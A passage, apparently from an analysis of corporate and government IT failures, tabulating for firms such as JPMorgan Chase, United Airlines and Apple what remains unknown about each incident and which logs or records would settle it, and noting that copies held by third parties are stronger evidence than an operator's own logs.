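| JPMorgan Chase | Which program had the bug, and whether data thieves had reached the payment systems | The program's change log, and a forensic review that dates the theft |
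| United Airlines | What failed | A timeline that names the failed component and the last change to it |
| Apple | Which update caused the trouble, and who released it | The release record, and the times at which Apple withdrew the update and services recovered |
| Marriott | Whether a burst of sign-in attempts came before the failure | Sign-in logs for the preceding hours, with the addresses behind any failed attempts |
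| NSA | Why the network had been unstable for weeks | Maintenance records for PHP and network logs for those weeks, which the intelligence committees could examine in secret |

An intruder with administrator access can edit logs, so copies held by others are better evidence than the operator's own. In the FAA case, the agency, L3Harris and the equipment makers should each have their own records and reasons to check one another's. Outside suppliers of United's crew systems may also have useful records, but the airline hasn't said which system failed.
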